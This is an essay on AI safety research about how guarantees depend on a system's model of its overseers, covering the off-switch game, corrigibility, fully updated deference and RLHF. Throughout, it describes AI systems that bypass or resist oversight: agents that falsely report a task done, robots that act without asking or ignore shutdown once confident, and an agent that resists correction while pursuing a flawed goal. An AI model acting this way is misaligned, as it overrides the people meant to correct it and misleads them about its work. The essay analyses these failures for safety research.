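# AI safety guarantees that depend on the system's model of its overseers

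## What it means for a guarantee to rest on a model of the overseer

The safety of many AI systems depends on their overseers, the people or groups who instruct the system, approve its actions, rate its outputs or can stop it. An ordinary user can be an overseer. Arguments that a supervised system is safe usually assume that the system, or the method that trained it, represents its overseers correctly. The overseer model is whatever in the system or its training represents what the overseers want and know, how they respond and when they are watching. If that model is wrong, a safety argument can fail even if every step of its proof is valid.

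An agent that handles an office worker's mail, calendar and purchases might be allowed to act alone, provided it asks before doing anything its user would object to. Asking first is a form of deference, which means letting the overseer decide; obeying an instruction to stop is another. Even a user with excellent judgement, who would refuse every harmful request, can refuse only if the agent asks, and it asks only when it predicts an objection. If it predicts no objection to sending a supplier the full client list, it sends the list, and the user finds out later or never.

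Software with this problem is already in use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model, a classifier, stands in for the user and blocks actions the user has not authorised. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, though the percentage is rough because the sample is small. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier identified the danger correctly but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier counted that as permission to overwrite the code's history. A longer list of dangerous commands would not have prevented these errors, because the classifier was wrong about what the user had authorised.

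### Guarantees are conditional

A safety guarantee is a conditional statement that the probability of harm stays below some bound if certain assumptions hold. For the office agent, the bound can be zero. If the agent asks before every action its user would object to, the user objects to every harmful action, and the agent obeys every refusal, then no harmful action goes ahead. This proof is valid, but only the third condition depends on the agent alone. The first depends on the agent's model of its overseer, and the second depends on the real user.

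*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a family of methods whose safety guarantees explicitly depend on a model. The methods use a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a probability bound that the system meets the specification *relative to the world model*. The guarantee therefore applies to the world as modelled, and the model has to include people wherever they affect the outcome. The paper's example of a self-driving car calls for models of humans and their preferences and objectives.

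A simple calculation in the same paper shows how errors in the world model weaken a safety guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that the verifier has proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that lower bound is only about 37 percent, even though the proof is correct.

For people, ε is hard to determine, partly because they adapt. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a car's record of a million safe miles may no longer show that it is safe if human drivers grow more aggressive around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) similarly notes that people react differently depending on the path a robot takes, so a world model has to represent those reactions too.

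Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest using a nondeterministic world model instead, which lists a set of possible behaviours for each person without choosing among them. The verifier must then prove safety for every behaviour in the set. For the office agent, the set might contain a user who reads every request and a user who approves everything unread. A proof that covers both is much stronger than one that covers only the careful reader, but it is also much harder to get, because asking for approval gives no protection when the user approves everything. The proof still applies only if the real user's behaviour is in the set.

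*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that complete verification of agents is impossible in practice and calls for a workable notion of "ε-safe" instead. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* responds to this type of objection by arguing that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that any particular assumption, such as one about how a tired user behaves, is true.

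### The four parts of an overseer model

A model of the overseer has to cover what the overseer wants, what they know, how they act on what they want and know, and when they are watching. The office agent can get any one of these wrong while getting the other three right.

The system misunderstands what the user wants when the user writes "clear my Friday," meaning internal meetings, and it cancels an interview with a job candidate. Instructions always leave gaps like this. OpenAI gives the same reason for revising its public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* states that models need to understand human intentions in situations that their instructions do not address.

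An overseer model can also be wrong about what the overseer knows. Suppose an agent tries to cancel a subscription, gets only as far as the exit survey, and reports success. It then asks whether it may delete the renewal reminder, and the user agrees. The user's wishes are clear, but they agreed while believing that the subscription had been cancelled. The belief model is the part of an overseer model that represents what the overseer thinks happened, given what they saw. This agent's belief model wrongly treats the user as informed. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents, recorded false reports of this kind. In 184 of the 440 episodes where a company put obstacles in the way and the subscription remained active, the agent told the user it was cancelled. One very small model accounted for 108 of those reports, so the rate does not carry over to stronger agents.

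A person's responses link what they want and know to what they do. The office agent gets this link wrong if it takes a quick "yes" to a small payment as a considered endorsement and infers that larger payments are welcome. Approval can track judgement only loosely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of requests to run individual actions but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. Most of the individual actions are probably harmless, but a model that fits users' answers to plans would still badly mispredict their answers to permission prompts.

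The remaining part of the model is the overseer's attention. The office agent might schedule a doubtful bank transfer for the next morning because it expects the user to read the evening log and stop it, when the user is actually on leave. Attention also fades during ordinary work. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so their overall rate may be lower than that of engineers with something to lose, though low stakes don't explain the decline within sessions as well.

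A single system can also have overseers who look at different times. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when risks require it. It distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers watch for trends across many tasks, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. A radiologist who corrects one AI-written report and a designer who looks for drift over several months catch different errors at different times.

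The parts also affect one another. An agent that is unsure what its user wants can ask more often, but asking also changes the user whose answers it is trying to predict. *Safety Sentry* (2026), which proposes a way to decide whether an agent should carry out an action, ask first or refuse, cites long-standing research that frequent confirmation prompts lead to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's proposals unchecked.

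### The overseer, the model and the assessor's assumptions

Anyone who designs or assesses a system makes assumptions about both the real overseer and the system's model of the overseer, and these assumptions are separate from that model. The model is misspecified if it differs from the real overseer in a way the system does not allow for. Misspecification does not necessarily undermine the guarantee, which can also fail without it.

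Suppose the office agent's model of its user is misspecified: it predicts that the user won't mind if contracts go to an outside lawyer, when the user would mind a great deal. An assessor who expected such mistakes has already required confirmation for every external attachment, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the prediction and still holds.

A guarantee can fail even when the agent's model of its user is accurate. Suppose that after some months an agent correctly predicts that its user will approve every request that arrives after lunch, while the assessor's safety argument assumes that the user reads each one. The argument is unsound, and the agent's accuracy makes the problem worse. A user who stops reading requests also stops objecting, so a rule to ask before objectionable actions gives the agent less and less reason to ask. If the agent and the assessor both wrongly assume an attentive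 user, the problem is harder to find, because the agent will pass tests built around that assumption.

Assessors can be misled by reasonable assumptions, such as that AI assistance makes people better at spotting unsafe plans. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), people judging detailed unsafe plans from the test set SafeAgentBench were right 89.7 percent of the time unaided, and 81.2 and 84.9 percent of the time with two forms of AI assistance. Their accuracy on safe plans went up. The comparison is observational, so it does not establish that the assistance caused the drop, but an assessor who assumed assisted reviewers were as accurate as unaided ones would have overestimated their reliability on unsafe plans.

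### Where the model sits

In some systems the designers write the overseer model down as a formula: a built-in overseer model. The clearest examples are assistance games, formal games in which a machine serves a human's goals and only the human knows what they are. (Researchers also call them cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL.) The machine has to learn the goals from the human's actions, so it needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, also take as their starting point, is Boltzmann-rational choice:

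P(a) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(b))

Here Q(a) is the value of option a to the person, the sum runs over all options, and a higher β means the person picks the better options more reliably. Say a morning meeting is worth 2 to the office worker and an afternoon meeting is worth 1. With β = 0, the worker picks at random and chooses the morning meeting with a probability of 50 percent. That probability rises to 73 percent with β = 1 and 95 percent with β = 3.

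Reward inference runs such a formula backwards to infer what a person wants from their choices, demonstrations or ratings. Suppose the agent thinks the worker is equally likely to prefer mornings or afternoons, by a margin of 1 either way, and then sees the worker choose a morning. If the agent assumes β = 3, it becomes 95 percent confident that the worker prefers mornings. If the worker really chooses with β = 1, the evidence justifies only 73 percent confidence. More data does not always solve such problems. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even unlimited data from most sources would leave several sets of preferences possible.

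The formula can also leave a person unable to correct the machine. In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a person and a robot build one of two block shapes, and only the person knows which. The robot interprets the person's moves as if the person were building alone. Placing a block at the side is the single best move for the right shape but one of two equally good moves for the wrong shape, so it favors the right shape by only two to one, however high β is. If the robot starts with more than two-thirds of its probability on the wrong shape, no move by the person will stop it from completing that shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot in this situation incorrigible. A corrigible system is disposed to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or avoiding them. The person regains control once the robot's formula allows for people who choose their moves to inform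 it.

Boltzmann rationality describes real people poorly in at least one more complex setting. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in Minecraft and compared several models of the human player. After three minutes, the model closest to Boltzmann rationality had finished 79 percent of a house, while human players had finished 25 percent. It also predicted the players' individual actions far worse than models that imitated recorded play.

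Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widespread method for training language models, contains an overseer model in two places. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A reward model, itself a neural network, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. The first overseer model is the Bradley–Terry model, a built-in assumption about raters that is used to turn comparisons into scores. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* gives the probability that a rater prefers answer w to answer l as exp(r(w)) / (exp(r(w)) + exp(r(l))), where r is the score. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with the score in place of β times the value. The second is the fitted reward model, which is a learned overseer model because the system acquires it in training and nobody wrote it down.

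Raters violate the assumption in known ways. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that their preferences can be circular and that raters differ in ways pairwise choices cannot reveal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may also reward a confident but wrong answer. The formula has no separate term for what the rater knew or how closely the rater was reading, so the score treats the effects of ignorance and haste as preferences.

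A language model may also have a model of its overseer in its internal representations, the patterns of activity from which it computes its output. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) reviews evidence that such representations exist for other subjects. For example, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board and used it to predict valid moves. Representations of users and raters could form in the same way, and an assessor could not read them directly. Some agents make part of the model explicit. The customer-service agent in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) lists possible answers to a question it might ask the user and estimates how likely that user is to give each one. An assessor can inspect these estimates but not the computation that produced them.

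All of these assumptions need to be recorded, and they could be recorded in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and includes the conditions under which the argument holds in the scope. The assumption "The user reads each request before approving it" would belong there, where a reviewer could compare it with figures like those from the Claude Code testers.

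Researchers disagree about how to handle a guarantee's dependence on a model of the overseer. Some keep the human model and derive deference from it, as in the off-switch game, where a machine lets a person shut it down because it is uncertain what that person wants. Others remove the human model from the guarantee, so that obedience to a stop instruction does not depend on any prediction about the person who gives it. A third group still has systems learn from human feedback but corrects the feedback for what the overseer could not see. A fourth group holds that any human model may be wrong and that designers should limit the harm a wrong one can do.

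## Deriving deference from the system's model of the human

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. As the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A better goal would help, but nobody can write down everything a person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) leaves the goal open instead. Its robot serves one person's interests but is uncertain what they are, and treats the person's behaviour, including reaching for the off switch, as evidence about those interests. If the person switches the robot off, its plan was probably bad for that person, so it has no reason to resist.

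This view is attractive mainly because helpfulness and restraint come from the same reasoning. The robot doesn't need a separate rule about the off switch, and its goal might give it reasons to get around such a rule. An earlier proposal by Soares and colleagues added a rule of this kind to a fixed goal, but at best it made the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. The robot in the off-switch game prefers to keep the switch working. It can also distinguish a person's decision to stop it from a lightning strike, which carries no information about what anyone wants.

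Designers need a sound method for learning human values, not a complete list of them. The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange in which Russell compares this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Someone with no hope of guessing the answer can still write down an algorithm and prove it correct.

### The game and its main theorem

The robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human, and only the human knows U. The robot moves first. It can disable its off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Both players receive the same payoff.

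| Robot's move | Human would allow the action | Human would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Averaged over the robot's beliefs about U, waiting is worth E[π(U)U]. A robot that doesn't wait will act if it expects the action to be good and switch itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The robot's incentive to leave the decision to the human is the difference:

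Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least zero, so π(U)U equals max(U, 0). Since max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0, so Δ cannot be negative. If the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, Δ is positive and waiting is the only best move.

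*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the theorem with an example from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

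The same reasoning underlies I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on the value of information, which shows that an agent maximising expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it decides. Alice's answer reveals whether U is positive or negative, which is all the robot needs to know to choose between booking and not booking. The argument holds even if the robot is almost sure its plan is good, although Δ shrinks as the robot grows more confident.

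The robot defers only because it believes that the human's choices follow the human's interests. Suppose it instead believed that the human would allow any action, good or bad, with a fixed probability p. Waiting would then be worth p·E[U], which is never more than max(E[U], 0), so the robot would have no reason to wait.

### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a case where deference would be wrong: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. To study less extreme cases, they assume a human who errs more often when little is at stake:

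π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, allowing the action (worth U) and switching off (worth 0). Their paper defines β the other way up, so that zero means a perfect human; here a higher β still means fewer mistakes. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², waiting is strictly best exactly when

σ²·β·E[π(U)(1 − π(U))] > |μ|·Pr(C)

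where C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The right-hand side is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random. The left-hand side combines the robot's uncertainty with how closely the human's choices follow the action's value.

In a simpler case, the action is worth either 1 or −1, and the robot is 90 percent sure that it is worth 1. Acting at once is worth 0.8. If the human judges correctly with probability s, waiting is worth s − 0.1, so the robot waits only if s is above 90 percent. In general, this robot defers only to people it considers more reliable than itself. It waits for a human with β = 3, who is right 95 percent of the time, but acts without permission when the human has β = 1 and is right 73 percent of the time.

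*The Veto Variable* (2026) restates that the result depends on the agent having calibrated uncertainty and seeing the human's interventions as sufficiently rational signals. Designers can't secure deference just by making the robot more uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was larger with eight possible actions than with one.

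### How little doubt about the human it takes

Neth changes the hotel example so that Rob is more confident. The booking is now worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, again with every value equally likely, so Rob is 90 percent sure she would like it. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking a perfectly reliable Alice has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob still asks, but he gains only 0.5 by doing so.

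Now let Alice give the wrong answer with probability ε. The line might be noisy, or she might be lying, fooling herself or answering strategically. She then refuses a hotel she would like with probability ε and accepts one she would dislike with the same probability. Asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

The expected value of asking falls below 40, the value of acting without asking, once the error rate ε passes 0.5/41, or about 1.2 percent. The threshold depends heavily on Rob's confidence. In Russell's version, where Rob is 60 percent sure, asking remains best up to an error rate of about 31 percent. If the booking were worth between −1 and 99, making Rob 99 percent sure, he would stop asking at an error rate of about 0.01 percent. Neth concludes more generally that for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot will not ask.

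The ε in this calculation is Rob's estimate of how often Alice errs, which may differ from her actual error rate. The table shows the results for the four combinations in which the estimated and actual rates are each 0 or 5 percent, assuming Rob's beliefs about the hotel are right.

| Error rate Rob believes | Alice's actual error rate | What Rob does | Average value to Alice | Chance of an unwanted booking |
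|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | Asks | 40.5 | 0% |
| 0% | 5% | Asks | 38.45 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0% | Books without asking | 40 | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | Books without asking | 40 | 10% |

Whether Rob asks depends only on what it believes. In the third row, Alice never makes a mistake, so every assumption about the real overseer holds, and Rob still bypasses her. The average values are close together, but the chance of an unwanted booking rises from zero to 10 percent. That matters more if the action is irreversible. Neth gives the example, also from Russell, of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A confident robot might carry it out without asking anyone.

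Neth sees little promise in building robots that believe people never err, a fix the second row may suggest. A robot that can't imagine misleading signals, Neth argues, would do badly at many real tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

Errors reduce the value of asking by 41ε, of which 40.5ε comes from Alice refusing hotels she would like and only 0.5ε from her accepting hotels she would dislike. Suppose she never refused a good hotel but approved 86 percent of the bad ones, which is roughly how often Anthropic's paid testers let a dangerous command through. Asking would still be worth 40.07, slightly more than booking at once. As long as asking is free, an overseer who approves nearly everything therefore gives the robot no reason to stop asking, though asking hardly protects anyone. The robot stops asking when it believes its overseer often says no by mistake.

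Neth also shows that the link between deference and the value of information is weaker than it looks. Good's theorem gives a robot a reason to hear evidence before choosing freely, but not a reason to defer, since a robot that defers has to accept the answer. At ε = 2 percent, deferring is worth 39.68, while hearing Alice's answer and then choosing is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said.

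Neth accepts that Rob is behaving sensibly if its initial beliefs are reasonable, since its confidence is then justified and a refusal from Alice is likely to be a mistake. But the game was meant to spare designers from specifying human values correctly, and they now have to specify the robot's initial beliefs about those values correctly, which is presumably just as hard.

### Agents that do not value information

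Neth raises another objection that applies even if Alice never errs. Good's theorem covers only agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs by conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule. Other agents can rationally turn down free information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome, as in Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. An agent that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones may do the same. Designers might want either kind of agent because it seems more cautious.

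Exact conditionalization is also computationally intractable in general, so real systems can at best approximate it. According to Neth, an agent that gives any probability to updating wrongly should refuse free information in at least one situation.

It is unclear how often such situations would arise, and the robot might still ask in most of them. But a single exception is enough to defeat a proof that a robot always defers. Neth describes the resulting dilemma, in which strong assumptions yield interesting guarantees that may not apply to any real system, while weak assumptions apply widely but prove little. Neth also points out that nothing in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. It is therefore uncertain whether the theorem, or the objections to it, will describe such systems well.

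### What the human cannot see

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption but still assumes that the human is rational, that human and machine share the same payoffs, and that asking the human carries no penalty. It finds that the best joint strategy can require the machine to act without asking.

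In their main example, an assistant writes code to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy type, made for 1.0, or the modern type, made for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
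|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so the human agrees. The average payoff is then 1. It rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. But the assistant then also runs legacy code on version 2.0, which a fully informed human would have refused.

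The obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell the human what it knows. If it can communicate everything, always deferring is again among the best strategies, and in this example it would be worth 2. Partial remedies can reduce deference. In a variant constructed by Garber and colleagues, the assistant always asks when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, but asks about only one of the two types of code when the human can see the full number. They also construct cases where giving the assistant more ways to send messages makes it defer less. They don't know how common such cases are in practice, but an assessor can't assume that a better-informed overseer will always get more deference.

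### More than one round

A robot that switches itself off gives up everything it could have done later. The original game leaves out this loss because it ends after one move. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two actions, one worth −1 to the human and the other worth 1. The robot knows neither value. It proposes the first action, and the human tells it to switch off. The robot correctly infers that the first action is bad. But 99 rounds remain and the second action might be good, so a robot that maximises expected value stays on and proposes the second action next. It has disobeyed a shutdown instruction even though the human is rational and the robot's model of the human is correct.

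Allowing the human a third reply, "wait", meaning "drop this proposal but stay on", repairs this. A rational human who sees any value in the other action will say "wait", so the robot can infer from "off" that nothing else it could do is worthwhile and that it has no reason to stay on. The repair depends on people choosing the right reply. If someone panics and shouts "off" when "wait" would have been better, a robot that models panic accurately has a reason to keep running.

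The failure is fairly mild, since the robot never carries out the action the human rejected. Longer games add another problem, because people tire of answering questions. Garber and colleagues note that the main results of the off-switch game hold only if asking for human feedback doesn't reduce the payoff. If each question reduces it even very slightly, a robot that is confident enough will skip the question.

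### Whether a good model should obey

The user may want some of these failures of deference. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that a robot with a good model of its owner should sometimes disobey. A self-driving car should give up control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

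In Milli and colleagues' model, a person gives the robot an order at each step, and the robot either follows it or does something else. The person knows how much each feature of an outcome matters, and the robot has to infer this from the orders. A robot that always obeys can never do better than the orders it receives, but one that learns from all the orders so far can correct for occasional mistakes. Milli and colleagues prove that the optimal robot of this second kind does at least as well on average as the obedient one at every step, and that it obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. As the optimal robot learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

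These results assume that the robot has the right model, and Milli and colleagues also examine what happens when it doesn't. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, orders that reflect it look like mistakes, and the robot overrides them. Suppose Rob's model of hotels has no term for noise. If Alice asks for a worse room at the back of the building because it is quieter, Rob treats her request as a mistake and overrides it. In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed more than they should have and sometimes did worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots whose models included irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but they still learned the right preferences in the end.

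A wrong estimate of how often the person errs can be harmless, depending on how the robot learns. If the robot simply picks the preferences that best explain the orders, assuming the wrong β scales all the estimated preferences by the same factor, so the robot still ranks its options the same way. The wrong β can change what the optimal robot does, because that robot also weighs its initial beliefs against the orders, and β determines how much the orders count.

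The simpler method also allows a check for missing features. A robot with the right features, acting on its own inference from the first order it receives, should almost always choose the ordered action. Milli and colleagues therefore have the robot obey its first ten orders unconditionally and record how often its inference from a single order would have led to the same action. If the actions often differ, the robot probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were. They advise aiming for robots that judge when to obey, but erring on the side of obedience for now.

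### Fully updated deference

A machine that defers to humans because it is uncertain may stop deferring as it learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls this the problem of fully updated deference and raises it as an objection to the approach of Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* explains the argument with a deliberately absurd example.

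Designers build an AI that learns what humans want, but a flaw in the learning method leaves it with three equally likely theories: humans want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer rushes to switch it off. The AI rules out the first theory, so if it picks one of the other two, it has an even chance of being right. Its uncertainty so far favours deference, because it might do better by its own standards to let the humans switch it off and pursue what they want, provided that this overlaps enough with the true theory.

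But the AI can do better by refusing to be switched off, finding out which of the two theories is true, and then acting on it. It would then have nothing left to learn from the humans' decisions. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist while it is still uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, and they note that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide.

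The objection is strongest when the learning method is flawed. It matters little that the machine eventually stops deferring if the method leads to the right values, but if it leads to the wrong ones, people need the off switch most when the machine has no reason to respect it. The machine's uncertainty covers only the possibilities its designers gave it, so it does not protect against an error in the method itself, such as a wrong rule for inferring preferences from behaviour. Ryan Carey's counterexamples, in which misspecified models make robots ignore shutdown instructions, support this objection.

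MIRI also doubts that anyone could build the uncertainty into current systems, which learn by gradual adjustment and have no obvious place for it. Russell replies that future systems may combine deep learning with parts that people can program. Yudkowsky agrees that a correct learning method would be much simpler than a full description of human preferences, but says that nobody has one and that a flawed one does nothing to keep a machine under control. Russell maintains that the machine would still allow people to switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper, since it starts from weak assumptions and becomes certain only gradually. That answer is convincing if the machine's initial assumptions don't rule out the truth and it has a correct model for interpreting people. Yudkowsky's objection concerns the case where either condition fails, and the theorem does not establish how likely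 that case is.

Defenders of assistance games also question whether anyone wants unconditional deference. An office agent that asked before filing every message would be useless. Most users probably want an agent that asks when it is in doubt and otherwise works without asking. On this view, it is good that deference fades, as long as the agent is calibrated, meaning that it is right 99 percent of the time when it is 99 percent sure.

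An agent with a misspecified model of its user can lose its calibration without noticing. Suppose the agent is convinced that its user likes morning meetings and is merely grumpy before coffee. It will then interpret every complaint about a morning meeting as grumpiness, so no complaint will change its belief. Calibrated deference describes what users want from an assistant well, but it does not protect them from an assistant that is confidently wrong about them.

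### Recent repairs and their assumptions

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 fill gaps in the original game, which takes the robot's uncertainty about the human as given. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lets the robot learn from the human's past choices and proves the main results again: a robot always defers to a rational human if asking is free, and defers to an error-prone one only if it is uncertain. The paper also proves that if messages have a cost, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human. In 1,000 simulations where robots learned from 30 error-prone choices, those that kept only a single best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred, while those that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. This counts against using standard neural networks that output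 one estimate with no measure of uncertainty.

Benavoli and colleagues identify another reason people can seem irrational. People often can't rank their options, because one is better in some respects and worse in others. If a questionnaire forces them to choose, they may choose differently each time, and the robot will conclude that they are unreliable. Neth calculates that this belief can be enough to stop the robot from asking. Letting people answer that they can't choose would avoid this. But the proofs by Benavoli and colleagues assume that the robot knows how noisy the human's choices are and starts with the correct distribution over possible preferences. They don't cover a robot that merely believes the error rate is 5 percent, like the one in the hotel table.

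*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions a more basic assumption, that the human has a utility function for the robot to learn. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some values have no common measure. If so, the "true" utility function does not exist, and every function the robot thinks might be correct is wrong. Benavoli and colleagues partly address this by allowing a person to have several competing utility functions, but their robot still has to learn what those functions are.

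Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address the case in which a person could not stop the robot from building the wrong block shape. In their solution, the robot models the person as someone who anticipates how a literal-minded robot would interpret each move and chooses moves accordingly. The robot then treats a block placed at the side as certain evidence of one shape, whatever it believed beforehand. It can work this out about as quickly as it could plan the task if it already knew the goal. The result applies to games where each goal has its own signalling move that has no downside for the person, and it assumes that the person almost never errs and chooses moves to inform the robot. Someone who wants the other shape and doesn't think about signalling would place a block at the side half the time, and the robot would then confidently build the wrong shape.

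*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that lead a human and an assistant, each learning separately, to nearly optimal behaviour over repeated play. This is an advance, because earlier methods for solving assistance games were often too slow to use. But the algorithms prescribe how both the human and the assistant learn, and an ordinary user won't follow a learning algorithm.

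*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to a sequence of situations, in each of which the AI either acts or asks. The original game is a special case. The AI's willingness to ask comes from the rewards it learns in training, so it doesn't need to be uncertain about what the human wants. This avoids the worry that deference will fade as the AI learns more about people's preferences, but deference then depends on whether training rewards the AI for asking when asking matters.

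## Taking the human model out of the guarantee

If a machine obeys a stop button only because its model of the human implies that it should, one mistake in that model can make both the machine's judgement and the button fail. Suppose a machine has a 10 percent chance of misunderstanding what people want, and its stop button has a 10 percent chance of failing for unrelated reasons. Both failures happen together 1 percent of the time. If the button works only when the machine understands people correctly, they happen together at least 10 percent of the time. This is the main reason to make shutdown and correction depend on something smaller than a model of the human.

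A guarantee is also easier to check if it depends on something smaller than a full model of a person. An assessor can read every line of a short program that detects whether someone has pressed a button, but nobody can check a full model of a person's wants, knowledge, responses and attention that way.

Even a correct account of what people want might not protect their ability to override an AI system. *The Veto Variable* considers an agent that is certain of its goal and sees no value in being corrected. Such an agent gains from making an override less likely, even if its goal is human welfare. That goal rules out killing people, but it hardly rules out managing the few who can override the agent, because their welfare is a tiny part of the total.

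### What a corrigible system should do

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues list four things a corrigible system does. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It repairs safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

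They then narrow the problem to a single shutdown button and look for a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
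5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

None of the five mentions what the programmers want or know. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met them all.

They doubt that uncertainty about goals will make an agent accept correction. Their deliberately crude example is an agent that should maximise people's internal satisfaction but doesn't know what satisfies them. It would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. As with fully updated deference, the agent's uncertainty doesn't extend to the flaw in how it learns.

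They also don't trust penalties for deception. An agent that still gains from misleading its programmers will look for ways to do it that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. A better design would not give the agent an incentive to deceive in the first place.

### A sign error that no instruction can correct

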